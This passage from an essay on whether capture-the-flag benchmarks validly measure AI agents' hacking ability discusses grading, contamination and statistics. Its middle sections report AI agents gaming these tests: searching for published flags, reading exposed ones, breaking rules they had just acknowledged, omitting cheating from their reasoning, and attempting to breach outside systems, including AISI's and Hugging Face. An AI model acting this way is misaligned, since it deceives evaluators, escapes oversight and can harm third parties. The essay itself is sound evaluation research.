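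| Signal of success | A correct flag | The attacker has to judge the effect | Irrelevant easiness |
| Time scale | Hours or days, or a fixed number of steps | Days to months | Underrepresentation, or irrelevant difficulty if the limit is tight |
| Live defenders | None in a Jeopardy contest | Sometimes staff who watch and respond | Underrepresentation |
| Cost of a wrong claim or a crash | A rejected string or a restart | Wasted work, an outage or detection | Underrepresentation |
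| Deliberate obfuscation | Common in reverse engineering puzzles | Present in some programs, absent from many | Mostly irrelevant difficulty |
| Guessing the puzzle writer's idea | Sometimes necessary | No equivalent | Irrelevant difficulty |

### Work that challenges leave out

Size changes the task because people have to choose what to read in a large program. Someone who spends ten seconds on each line can read a 200-line program in about half an hour, but a million lines would take nearly 70 working weeks. An LLM agent reads much faster but also has to choose, because it has a limited budget and can lose track of what it read earlier.

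Organisers often leave out realism on purpose. Ten of those who responded to Votipka and colleagues avoided realistic challenges to focus attention on particular concepts, and six did so to keep the exercise fun. Google's organisers accepted that real tests require reconnaissance, the early work of finding out what is there, but thought that in a contest it would either be "mostly luck based" or take up most of the weekend.

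Protective measures matter as much as size. For example, modern systems often place parts of a program at random memory addresses so that an attacker can't predict where to find them, but a challenge writer can switch this off. *ExploitBench* (2026) criticises other benchmarks for relying on small programs, artificial test set-ups or disabled defences. It tests agents on 41 flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, in the configuration that real attackers face.

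Testing agents only on undefended targets can miss a complete failure to get past defences. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PACEbench, which put firewalls for web traffic in front of software with known flaws. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a firewall, though those results date from 2025 and current agents may do better.

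Jeopardy challenges also have no staff who might notice an attack. This probably matters less than it seems, because defenders are often slow. *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security* (Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues) cites a median of 11 days in 2024 before anyone detected an intruder, down from 205 days in 2014. A noisy agent might therefore finish before anyone responds. However, the 11 days include what intruders do after exploiting a flaw, such as moving between machines, which a test of exploitation alone doesn't cover.

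Mistakes matter little in a contest because someone can restart a challenge after an agent crashes it. In production, a crash in a hospital's booking system could delay treatment and alert the staff, and a false report of a flaw wastes the maintainers' time. Two agents can have equal CTF scores even though one works carefully and the other tries every destructive command it can. How much this matters depends on who is using the agent. A company testing its own systems has to avoid outages, but a criminal may care only about not getting caught.

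### The guarantee that a flaw exists

CTF solvers know that the program contains a planted flaw. Suppose it has ten functions and the flaw is in one of them. A solver who has correctly ruled out nine knows that the flaw is in the tenth. In production software, someone who has ruled out nine functions has learned little about the next one, and there may be no exploitable flaw to find.

The guarantee also hides false alarms. Suppose a hypothetical solver flags 90% of flawed functions and 10% of sound ones. In a benchmark where every function is flawed, it scores 90% and raises no false alarms. In a production codebase with 100 flawed functions and 99,900 sound ones, it flags 90 of the flawed functions and 9,990 of the sound ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are right.

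The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of functions that are flawed, s is the share of flawed functions that the solver flags, and f is the share of sound functions that it flags by mistake. When flaws are rare, f matters far more than s. If the solver found all 100 flaws, its alarms would still be right only 1% of the time. If it instead cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 0.1%, they would be right 47% of the time. A benchmark in which every item is flawed measures s and provides no information about f.

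This example is about finding flaws, but when the task is to exploit them, a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. An agent that tries to exploit everything it flags can therefore avoid making false claims. At ten minutes per alarm, it would still need 1,680 hours to investigate 10,080 alarms and get at most 90 exploits. Running many copies at once would finish the work sooner but wouldn't lower its total cost. A failed exploit also doesn't prove that a function has no flaws, so the agent has to decide when to give up.

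A flag also makes it clear when the task is finished. With real software, an attacker may cause a crash and not know whether it can lead to anything useful. *ExploitBench* divides the route from reaching the flawed code to taking full control into 16 measurable steps, with a crash among the early ones. Votipka and colleagues found challenges in ten exercises that confirm progress before the exploit works, by changing their output when the solver is on the correct path.

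Missotten and colleagues object that the challenges on popular platforms are obviously vulnerable by design and include explicit hints that attackers rarely get. A solver can sometimes rule out most of the possible flaws from the category label alone, although a real attacker may learn even more from a version number that matches a known flaw.

### Obstacles that real attackers don't meet

Some differences make challenges harder. The organisers of one exercise gave the hint "login as admin" and showed a login page, but Votipka and colleagues found that solvers had to register an account and exploit a search page instead. The administrator account seemed irrelevant to the solution. Four exercises used inconsistent flag formats, so a solver could find the right string and not recognise it. Failing for either reason is weak evidence that a solver can't exploit software.

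Obfuscation is a less clear case. Writers of reverse engineering puzzles may scramble a program's code to make it harder to understand. Some companies do the same to prevent copying, and malware authors do it to avoid detection, so being able to read obfuscated code is useful outside competitions. But much production software isn't obfuscated, and open-source programs have public source code. An agent that fails on a heavily obfuscated puzzle might still do well against an ordinary web server.

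A challenge can also be harder than real work because it has only one flaw. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding and exploiting any given flaw, so it solves 10% of single-flaw challenges. If a production system has 20 such flaws and the agent's chances with each are independent, it will exploit at least one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real flaws vary in difficulty and the chances aren't fully independent, so 88% is only an illustration, but an agent with a low score could still be dangerous to badly maintained software.

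Benchmarks for AI agents can add obstacles of their own. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, and gave them 30 steps per challenge. With more steps, the best agent solved about two more of the 36 challenges. Real attackers rarely face such a step limit, though their time and money are limited. *HackWorld* also accepted flags with up to five wrong characters, because the agents sometimes misread text on the screen. Without that allowance, the score would have partly measured how accurately they read it.

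### The case for the CTF format

CTFs have lasted partly because they are legal. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) notes that people first valued them as lawful places to practise attack and defence, and *CTF for education* (2026) says that learners can use them safely without supervision. Breaking into a production system without permission is a crime in many countries and could cause serious harm, even as a test.

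Simplicity also has advantages. A short program lets a tester examine one skill at a time, whereas a failure against a large system could have many causes. Votipka and colleagues defend simplified challenges for teaching because these reduce repetitive work and help beginners get started. They suggest moving learners gradually towards realistic programs, or including one realistic challenge for each type of problem.

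Ren and colleagues chose the CTF format for its objective marking and standard, repeatable scenarios. Repetition matters because agents are inconsistent. In one study that He and colleagues cite, researchers ran the same attack scenario 100 times per agent, and success rates ranged from 25% for one agent to 85% for another. With a single attempt, each agent would have scored either 0% or 100%. Missotten and colleagues accept that realistic tests are harder to repeat, because the environment becomes unpredictable as well as the agent, and a simulated campaign can last months.

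These are good reasons to use challenges, but they justify only some of the differences from production software. Testers can use short programs to isolate a skill, as long as they interpret the score as a measure of that skill. They can leave out live defenders, who would respond differently each time, to keep conditions repeatable, and they can use a flag to mark results objectively. These reasons don't show that the omitted work is easy, or that an agent with the separate skills can combine them.

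The law rules out attacking other people's live systems, but not testing private copies of the same software. *ExploitBench* uses flags to score agents on a real browser engine, and one of the exercises that Votipka and colleagues reviewed recreates vulnerable programs from public bug reports. The most advanced contests may already require zero-days, according to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. Such contests keep the CTF format without the homework-style code. Descriptions of targets as realistic still need checking, because Ren and colleagues present their 36 targets as web applications with authentic vulnerabilities, but all of them are CTF challenges from NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and InterCode-CTF.

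An exploit test can be legal, repeatable and objective without hints, disabled defences or a guaranteed flaw. A tester could remove the titles and categories, leave the usual protections on, and include some programs with no planted flaw to count false alarms. Marking would become a little harder, because a solver might find a real flaw in a program the tester believed was sound.

Critics in the security industry want larger changes. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios in July 2026 that current tests measure only the "bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). Armadin sells automated attack testing, so he has a commercial interest in that view. He also said that more realistic tests carry a risk because capable agents try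 to break out of the test environment and into the systems that host it.

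## Whether a captured flag shows that the agent exploited anything

An automatic grader gives the same result whether the agent exploited the planted flaw, found the flag in a file that someone forgot to remove, looked up a published solution or remembered one from training. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* gives a reasonable defence of this design: exploitation is open-ended, so most benchmarks grade the outcome instead of the method. A grader that required one method would fail a solver who found a better one.

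If an agent got the flag through a shortcut instead of an exploit, Kane's scoring inference fails. Evaluators have to read the agent's traces to check what it did, which is the substantive aspect of Messick's validity framework.

### Tracing each flag to its source

Milner and colleagues built a system called CTF-ABACUS to do this. They ran six models, which made 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from InterCode-CTF, Cybench, Hack The Box and CTFTiny. For each attempt, the system arranges the agent's actions and their outputs into an ordered trace. Text matching finds where the flag first appears and when the agent submits it. Identifying the first action that actually attacks the target takes judgement, so two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, label every trace separately. If the flag came from the target after such an action, the system records an executed attack.

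Security researchers then re-judged 92 traces without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that an attack had produced the flag and 86.7% of its verdicts that no attack had. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning. The table shows the results using Claude's labels, with some counts calculated from the published shares.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
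|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Reasoning that human reviewers verified | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed where the agent could read it | 151 | 14.3% |
| Memory or an outside source | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,056 | 100% |

The last three kinds make up the 16.2% of flags obtained through neither an attack nor verified reasoning. Exposed flags outnumber remembered and looked-up ones by almost nine to one. Writing new challenges would therefore have removed only a small part of the problem, because a new challenge can also expose its flag.

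When only executed attacks count, every model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points, and the overall share of successful attempts drops from about 76% to 55%. The new ranking of the models has a correlation of only 0.60 with the old one. Small differences in how much each model lost were enough to change the order, so the new ranking isn't evidence that some models relied on shortcuts far more than others. Losses varied more between benchmarks, averaging 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF.

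This scoring is probably too strict. It rejects the 115 flags that agents worked out legitimately, and counting them would reduce the average loss from about 21 points to 12. It is also a poor fit for InterCode-CTF, because most of those tasks don't require an attack. If the task is to find a string hidden in a file, an agent that reads the file has solved it. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that on trivial challenges a legitimate solution can look like a shortcut.

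### Why cheaper checks fail

Reading whole traces takes a lot of work, so Milner and colleagues tried simpler detectors. One searched for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags that came from an attack as suspicious, and 29.0% of the rest, so it was almost useless. The same command can be legitimate in one trace and a shortcut in another. For example, listing the readable text inside a program is a normal way to study it, but sometimes that text includes the flag. Only the earlier steps show whether the agent did anything to earn it.

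Summary statistics for a whole attempt did little better. The best had an AUC of 0.617, meaning that it ranked a random trace of one kind above a random trace of the other about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking the agent how it got the flag is also unreliable. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often failed to acknowledge attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was often no help, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A written solution may not help either. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* describes contest entries with plausible early steps and a final script that only printed the flag, so the judges couldn't tell where the flag had come from.

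Keyword searches can also miss reasons for low scores. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpectedly poor results on Cybench. Some agents had refused to carry out key steps, calling them "too dangerous", while others had stopped halfway. A search for typical refusal phrases missed clear cases because models refuse in many ways. The usual scoring counts refusals as failures, although they aren't evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

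### What happened when agents could search the web

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. They work at Dreadnode, an AI security company. Thirteen of the challenges were cryptography and four were web, with no binary exploitation. The agents had web search, and each model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions:

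- **No rule:** the instructions didn't mention cheating.
- **Request:** the agent should exploit the actual flaw and not search for the flag or solution.
- **Warning:** a list of prohibited actions, with automatic failure for any of them.

This produced 1,518 traces. A language model read each one but tended to miss signs of cheating in traces longer than 100 messages. The researchers added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the model reconsider cases where the two disagreed, and left the remaining cases to a human reviewer.

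| Instructions | Challenges passed | Passes with signs of cheating | Clean passes | Attempts that included cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 132 | 33.0% |
| Request | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 174 | 18.6% |
| Warning | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 174 | 8.5% |

The middle row covers 21 models because one model barely acted in that condition. The instructions clearly reduced cheating, but eight models still had cheated passes after the warning. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 attempts to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the agent's own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven attempts under the warning, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

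The 37.1% is an upper limit on the share of passes that depended on cheating. The audit counts a search for the solution as cheating even if it finds nothing, so the figure can include passes where the agent then solved the challenge itself. A model may also look up an answer it could have worked out. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, only eight of them cleanly. When asked not to cheat, it passed 20, all cleanly. Its original score was about right, even though most of the passes behind it were poor evidence.

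Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated scores by up to five times, but that figure compares all passes with clean passes, so it doesn't account for tasks the model cheated on but could have solved honestly. If the 174 clean passes under the warning are a fair measure of honest ability, about 36 of the original 210 passes, or 17%, depended on cheating. This estimate is rough because each model had one attempt per condition, and the outcome changed between conditions 18.9% of the time even where no cheating occurred.

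On some challenges, models did cheat to pass where they rarely or never passed cleanly. With no rule, they passed three of the cryptography challenges 20 times in total, never cleanly. Under the request and the warning, they passed cleanly once in 129 attempts. One of the three, Robust CBC, also appears in the study by Milner and colleagues, where all six models recovered its flag without carrying out the intended attack because the flag was exposed. Ordinary scoring would have counted these as six successes, though none of Dreadnode's 22 models solved the challenge cleanly.

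### From 0.3% to 37.1%

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. They described this as a lower bound. Meerkat, a 2026 study cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench traces, or 3.4%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because CAISI's is a share of its logs and Meerkat's is a share of successful traces only.

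| Audit | What it counted | As a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Successes due to cheating | All attempts | 0.3% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Successes due to cheating | Successful attempts | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successful attempts | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule | Successes with any sign of cheating | All attempts | 15.4% |
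| AISI, its own cyber tasks | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | All attempts | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model |

Using the same denominator reduces Dreadnode's figure to 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's. Some of the remaining gap comes from the broader definition of cheating, and more of it probably comes from the difference in models. CAISI found only four successful cases of cheating on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by older models such as GPT-4o. Its agents also had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode supplied a search tool. The choice of challenges may matter too, since an agent has little reason to look up the answer to an easy one.

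Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because its instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags and solutions, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

Instructions may explain more of the difference between Dreadnode's and AISI's cheating rates, since AISI's tasks have explicit rules. Both groups tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each model, AISI's rate is well below Dreadnode's rate with no rule, and closer to Dreadnode's rate with the request or the warning. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs, compared with 56.5% of Dreadnode's with no rule, 30.4% after the request and 8.7% after the warning. The two groups used different tasks and tools, so this comparison is only suggestive, but readers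 clearly can't interpret a cheating rate without knowing what instructions the model received.

### Was Cybench treated unfairly?

Cybench did worst in the study by Milner and colleagues. Its median recovery rate was low, at 36%, and it had the largest share of flags (31.0%) obtained through neither an attack nor verified reasoning. Two features of the test probably made these results worse.

Some agents couldn't reach their targets. In one Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the organisers' published solution. In an InterCode-CTF attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. Milner and colleagues excluded 47 attempts that they couldn't evaluate but kept these two, and they don't say how many other attempts had the same problem.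 When a target is broken, an agent can get the flag only through a shortcut, which raises the shortcut share.

These failures also accidentally tested whether a captured flag shows exploitation, much like repairing the planted flaw, because exploitation was impossible but the agents still produced flags. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have run a similar test deliberately with coding benchmarks, as CAISI's *Background* to its audit describes. They made the tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. Doing the same with CTF challenges would take little effort and would show which ones let agents get the flag without exploiting the flaw.

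The other problem is the cap of three dollars per attempt. In Dreadnode's audit, the average attempt used about 3.7 million tokens (the units of text that models process), which would cost more than three dollars at any average price above 81 cents per million. A cap probably removes more honest solutions than shortcuts, because building an attack usually takes more work than reading an exposed flag. After Dreadnode asked the models not to cheat, the median among the five models in both studies was 12 clean passes out of 23, or 52%, well above the 36% recovery rate under the cap, which includes shortcuts. The comparison isn't exact, because Dreadnode's selection leaves out Cybench's hardest challenges, but the low recovery rate is weak evidence about what the agents could do with a larger budget.

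### Repairing a faulty grader

A benchmark can have a similar problem without using flags. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 known critical flaws in web applications, and its grader checks whether the agent has caused a specified effect, such as making the server unavailable. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways such a test can go wrong. A test lacks task validity if agents can complete a task without the relevant ability, or if capable agents can't complete it. It lacks outcome validity if the grader misjudges whether the agent completed the task.

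*CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how Zhu, Kellermann and Kang became suspicious when agents using GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a complex task. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they had contacted the server directly. The new version blocks this route on the three affected tasks, and success rates fell by up to 10%. On nine other tasks, the grader had accepted a log entry showing that the agent had sent a certain command, even if the command never ran. The new version instead requires the agent to extract data from the application's database, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

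That figure probably refers to the repaired tasks. Nine tasks are 22.5% of the benchmark, so the total score couldn't have fallen by 32.5 percentage points even if agents had gone from solving all of them to solving none. The error is still large for a grader that had appeared to check a concrete effect on real software.

CAISI found another loophole in its own version of CVE-Bench. In 4.8% of the logs, agents crashed the target by overwhelming it with data or requests, without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. CAISI has changed the rules so that this counts as a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends recording what the grader received and how it reached its result, as well as what the agent did, to make grading mistakes easier to find.

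### Credit for part of an attack

Partial credit uses traces to distinguish between agents that fail to capture the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used published solutions to ten challenges to define checkpoints, such as identifying a service or gaining initial access. An automated process used a language model to summarise each trace, then judged which checkpoints the agent had reached. The best of ten models completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag on any of the ten challenges, so ordinary scoring would have given them all the same score. The researchers also set a price limit on the models, so 35% isn't an estimate of what the strongest models could do.

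Checkpoints also have validity problems. Each of these challenges has one expected solution path, so an agent that found another way in could lose credit for steps it didn't need. Completing 35% of the checkpoints also doesn't mean having 35% of the ability, because finding a service may be easy compared with breaking into it. An attacker who never gets in may gain nothing from the earlier steps.

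### Whether finding a shortcut is hacking

Hackers use routes that designers didn't intend, so penalising agents for shortcuts may seem perverse. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that in security tests, cheating and competence are "expressions of the same underlying capability." An agent that can find weaknesses in a target can also look for them in the test, which may be easier to break.

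A flag captured through a shortcut is still convincing evidence of exploitation when the shortcut is itself an exploit. If an agent reads the flag through an unplanned flaw in the target program, the flag should count. It may be better evidence than the intended solution, because nobody planted the flaw for the agent to find. Breaking out of the test environment would also demonstrate real exploitation, though of different software. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get a benchmark solution. AISI describes a model that faced a misconfigured, unsolvable task and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A safety team that saw only that the model failed the challenge would miss this attempt, which was the most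 worrying result of the test.

Most of the shortcuts in these audits were much less impressive. Looking up a published solution is a useful skill against known flaws, since real attackers also search for public exploits, but zero-days have no published solutions. Reading an exposed flag is harder to classify. Companies do leave passwords in readable files, and an attacker needs to notice them. However, finding a flag that a careless benchmark builder left behind is weak evidence of how often an agent would find something similar elsewhere.

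CAISI holds that the evaluator's intent determines whether a measurement is valid, regardless of how the model understood the rules. This is compatible with Abdelnabi and colleagues' argument, because a shortcut can demonstrate one skill while invalidating the measurement of another. In practice, evaluators can address this by reporting clean solutions separately and describing the shortcuts, so that readers can judge them for the question they care about.

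Whether the agent stayed within the rules also matters more to some readers than to others. A company that hires a security tester expects the tester to attack only the agreed systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Most companies wouldn't use such agents as testers without supervision, but a criminal would find them no less useful.

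Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest two ways to make shortcuts easier to detect. Evaluators can hide random strings, called canaries, in places that an honest solver has no reason to look, and distrust the score of any agent that repeats one. They can also pay for an agent to attack the benchmark itself. If it can't cheat after spending, say, $10,000, successes that cost less are more likely to be genuine. Neither method would catch an agent that remembers the answer from training, because that agent doesn't need to access anything off limits.

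## Whether a score holds on challenges the agent has not seen

An agent can earn every flag honestly and still do much worse in next year's contest. The benchmark may have been too small to give a reliable success rate, or the agent may have learned the solutions during training. Both problems undermine Kane's generalization inference, which extends a result from the tasks in a test to other tasks of the same kind.

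### The margin of error on 40 challenges

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 40 challenges. If the 40 are a random sample from a large pool, the simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/40) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.13,

where p is the share solved and n is the number of challenges. The agent's true success rate on the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 88%. (Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 60% to 86%.) Halving the margin would take 160 challenges.

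Scores for single categories are even less certain. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 both solved all three of its web challenges, although Qwen 3 solved only 28% of the whole set. An agent that solves half of all such web challenges would solve all three one time in eight.

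The formula also assumes that the challenges are unrelated, but Cybench's 40 come from four competitions. Challenges from the same competition often share writers and a style, so an agent that solves one is more likely to solve another. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of challenges per competition and ρ is the correlation between results from the same competition. With ten challenges per competition and a modest ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 40 challenges then give about as much information as 21 unrelated ones, and the interval widens to 57% to 93%. NYU CTF Bench has more challenges, but they all come from CSAW, so it can't be used to estimate how much scores vary between competitions.

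Running the same challenges again can add little information about how an agent would do on new ones. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, gave GPT-5 the same 30 web challenges three times. With the simplest harness, it solved 12 of them every time, two twice, five once and 11 never, for 45 successes in 90 runs. Treating these runs as 90 separate challenges would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Using the average result for each of the 30 challenges gives 16 points, barely better than the 18 points from a single run. The extra runs helped so little because GPT-5 got the same result all three times on 23 of the 30 challenges.

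Small differences between models are often meaningless for the same reason. BB Arena, a benchmark with 100 private web and API targets, listed top scores of 22, 21, 21 and 18 in late November 2026. Each score has a margin of error of about eight points. Comparing two models target by target can reveal smaller differences, but even if the leader solved everything the fourth-placed model solved plus four more targets, the gap would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125).

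### Old challenges and live ones

After a contest, players publish write-ups of their solutions, which can end up in training data. To avoid this contamination, *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in contests that were still running. Its software presented all the agents to the organisers as one team and submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge. Each agent saw only its own progress, so it couldn't benefit from another agent's success.

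Six combinations of three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two harnesses (EnIGMA and D-CIPHER) had three attempts at each challenge. On 180 old challenges from NYU CTF Bench, they solved 14.4% on average. In five live competitions in July and August 2025, they solved 6.3%, and every combination did worse than on the old challenges. The published rates imply 176 live challenges. If all the challenges were unrelated, the 95% interval for the gap would be roughly 2 to 14 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

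The live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the events using weights from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions and weights them by participation, results and community votes. The live events averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. But a weight describes a whole event rather than its individual challenges, and three of the five live events had weights of about 25, below the old average. Nobody knows how much a given difference in weight should lower an agent's success rate. If difficulty explained half the gap, contamination would account for about four of the 14.4 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes.

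They also told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment." The success rate on the old challenges fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They attribute much of the drop to contamination, but the evidence is weak. Everything a model knows about security comes from training, so the instruction may have discouraged the use of legitimate knowledge too, and a difference of 14 solves could be due to chance.

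Web search had a larger effect, raising D-CIPHER's success rate on the old challenges from 12.59% to 24.07%, an extra 62 solves across the three models. The logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a write-up, so looking up solutions could account for the whole rise. The instructions also told the agent to start with a web search, which made it more likely to find published solutions.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much a known solution can help. CTF-Dojo is a training environment with 658 old challenges, and the researchers found write-ups for 150 of them. They gave six models these write-ups as hints, with the flags removed. The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217, an increase equal to about a third of the challenges that had write-ups. Contamination would probably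 have a smaller effect, because a write-up in the instructions is easier to use than one partly memorized in training.

Contamination matters less if it inflates every model's score equally, because the ranking would still be right. In the CTFusion experiment, GPT-4.1 came first, Gemini second and Claude third on both the old and the live challenges. This is only weak evidence that the ranking holds, since three models would finish in the same order by chance one time in six.

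### Competing against people

Newer agents do much better in live events, where no write-ups exist yet. In 2025, The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported that AI agents had beaten most human entrants in two tournaments run by Palisade Research, which studies AI risks. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested combinations of four harnesses and three Claude models on 17 challenges written for a 24-hour university contest. The best combination earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96 to run.

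The researchers tested 12 combinations and then picked the best, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect a lower score. Many of the human players also had an AI assistant. But the agents couldn't have memorised solutions to unpublished challenges, so some of their skill generalises.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared AI-assisted and human-only teams on the same 36 challenges in November 2025. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. The ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5% of teams, perhaps because the weaker human-only teams included many casual players. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, though the leading AI-assisted teams worked three to four times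 faster.

In August 2026, Hack The Box published results from a larger event in which teams could register AI agents alongside people. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one. Agents held 2.7% of the accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. The company warned that these results don't show that AI made the teams better (Woollacott, 2026, *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*). Strong teams may be quicker to adopt agents.

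Easier contests are now largely automated. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's contest at BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference. Sixteen teams solved every challenge, and the top ten had fully automated the work. In 2025, only the winner came close to a full score. The author, who finished fifth playing alone that year, estimated that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI.

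The hardest contests have stayed difficult for AI longer. In April 2026, Include Security reported that AI couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp, another elite contest, without human help. But its DEF CON evidence came from August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. In the Korean news report *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) writes that an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division at the July 2026 final of Codegate, a major international contest in Seoul. 유 also reports that combining several AI models was decisive for the winners, so the AI entrant lost to people who were using AI themselves.

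Live rankings often measure the combined performance of people and models. The CSAW contest described in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* addresses this by requiring logs and recording how much of the work each entry automated. In 2025, on challenges that required repeated testing and tool use, fully and partly automated entries completed more than entries in which a person directed the model throughout.

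A new challenge may also closely resemble old ones. Include Security points out that easier challenges are likely to be minor variations on puzzles models have already seen. A live contest rules out memorised flags, but an agent can still benefit from having trained on hundreds of similar solutions.

### The coaching test

Whether that kind of practice is a problem depends on what else it improves. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to check this, proposed by the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test. If their schoolwork also improves, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure, because pupils can do better on it without becoming more able.

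CTF-Dojo is an environment for training models on capture-the-flag challenges. Zhuo and colleagues had two open-weight models attempt the challenges, kept 486 traces in which a model captured the flag, and trained smaller Qwen3 models on them. The table shows the results for the largest of these, with 32 billion parameters. The average counts every challenge equally.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
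|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 65.9% | 83.5% | 17.6 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 10.4% | 5.7 |
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | 12.5 |
| Average | 22.0% | 31.9% | 9.9 |

The researchers had removed challenges that also appeared in the benchmarks, so the gains probably don't come from memorised answers. They also compared the model with one from an earlier project, Cyber-Zero, which had trained on 9,464 traces. But they measured the gains and made the comparison only on these three CTF benchmarks. This completes only half of Gulliksen's test, because the coaching raised the scores but we can't tell from these results whether it improved the models' ability to exploit production software.

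Exploitation ability may have risen less than the scores. The training traces and the benchmark runs used the same harness, so part of the gain may come from learning to operate it. Only ten of Cybench's 40 challenges are in web or binary exploitation, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean better exploitation. But learning to use tools and recover from errors could also help the models exploit production software.

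To finish the test, researchers could take the models from before and after training and run both on known flaws in production software, using a harness that neither had trained with. If the CTF scores rose but success on production software didn't, evaluators would have to discount the scores of any model that had practised on CTF challenges. The scores might still be useful for comparing models that hadn't practised, but developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to know which models those are. BB Arena keeps its own test targets private but sells similar ones for AI training.

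### Harnesses, budgets and attempts

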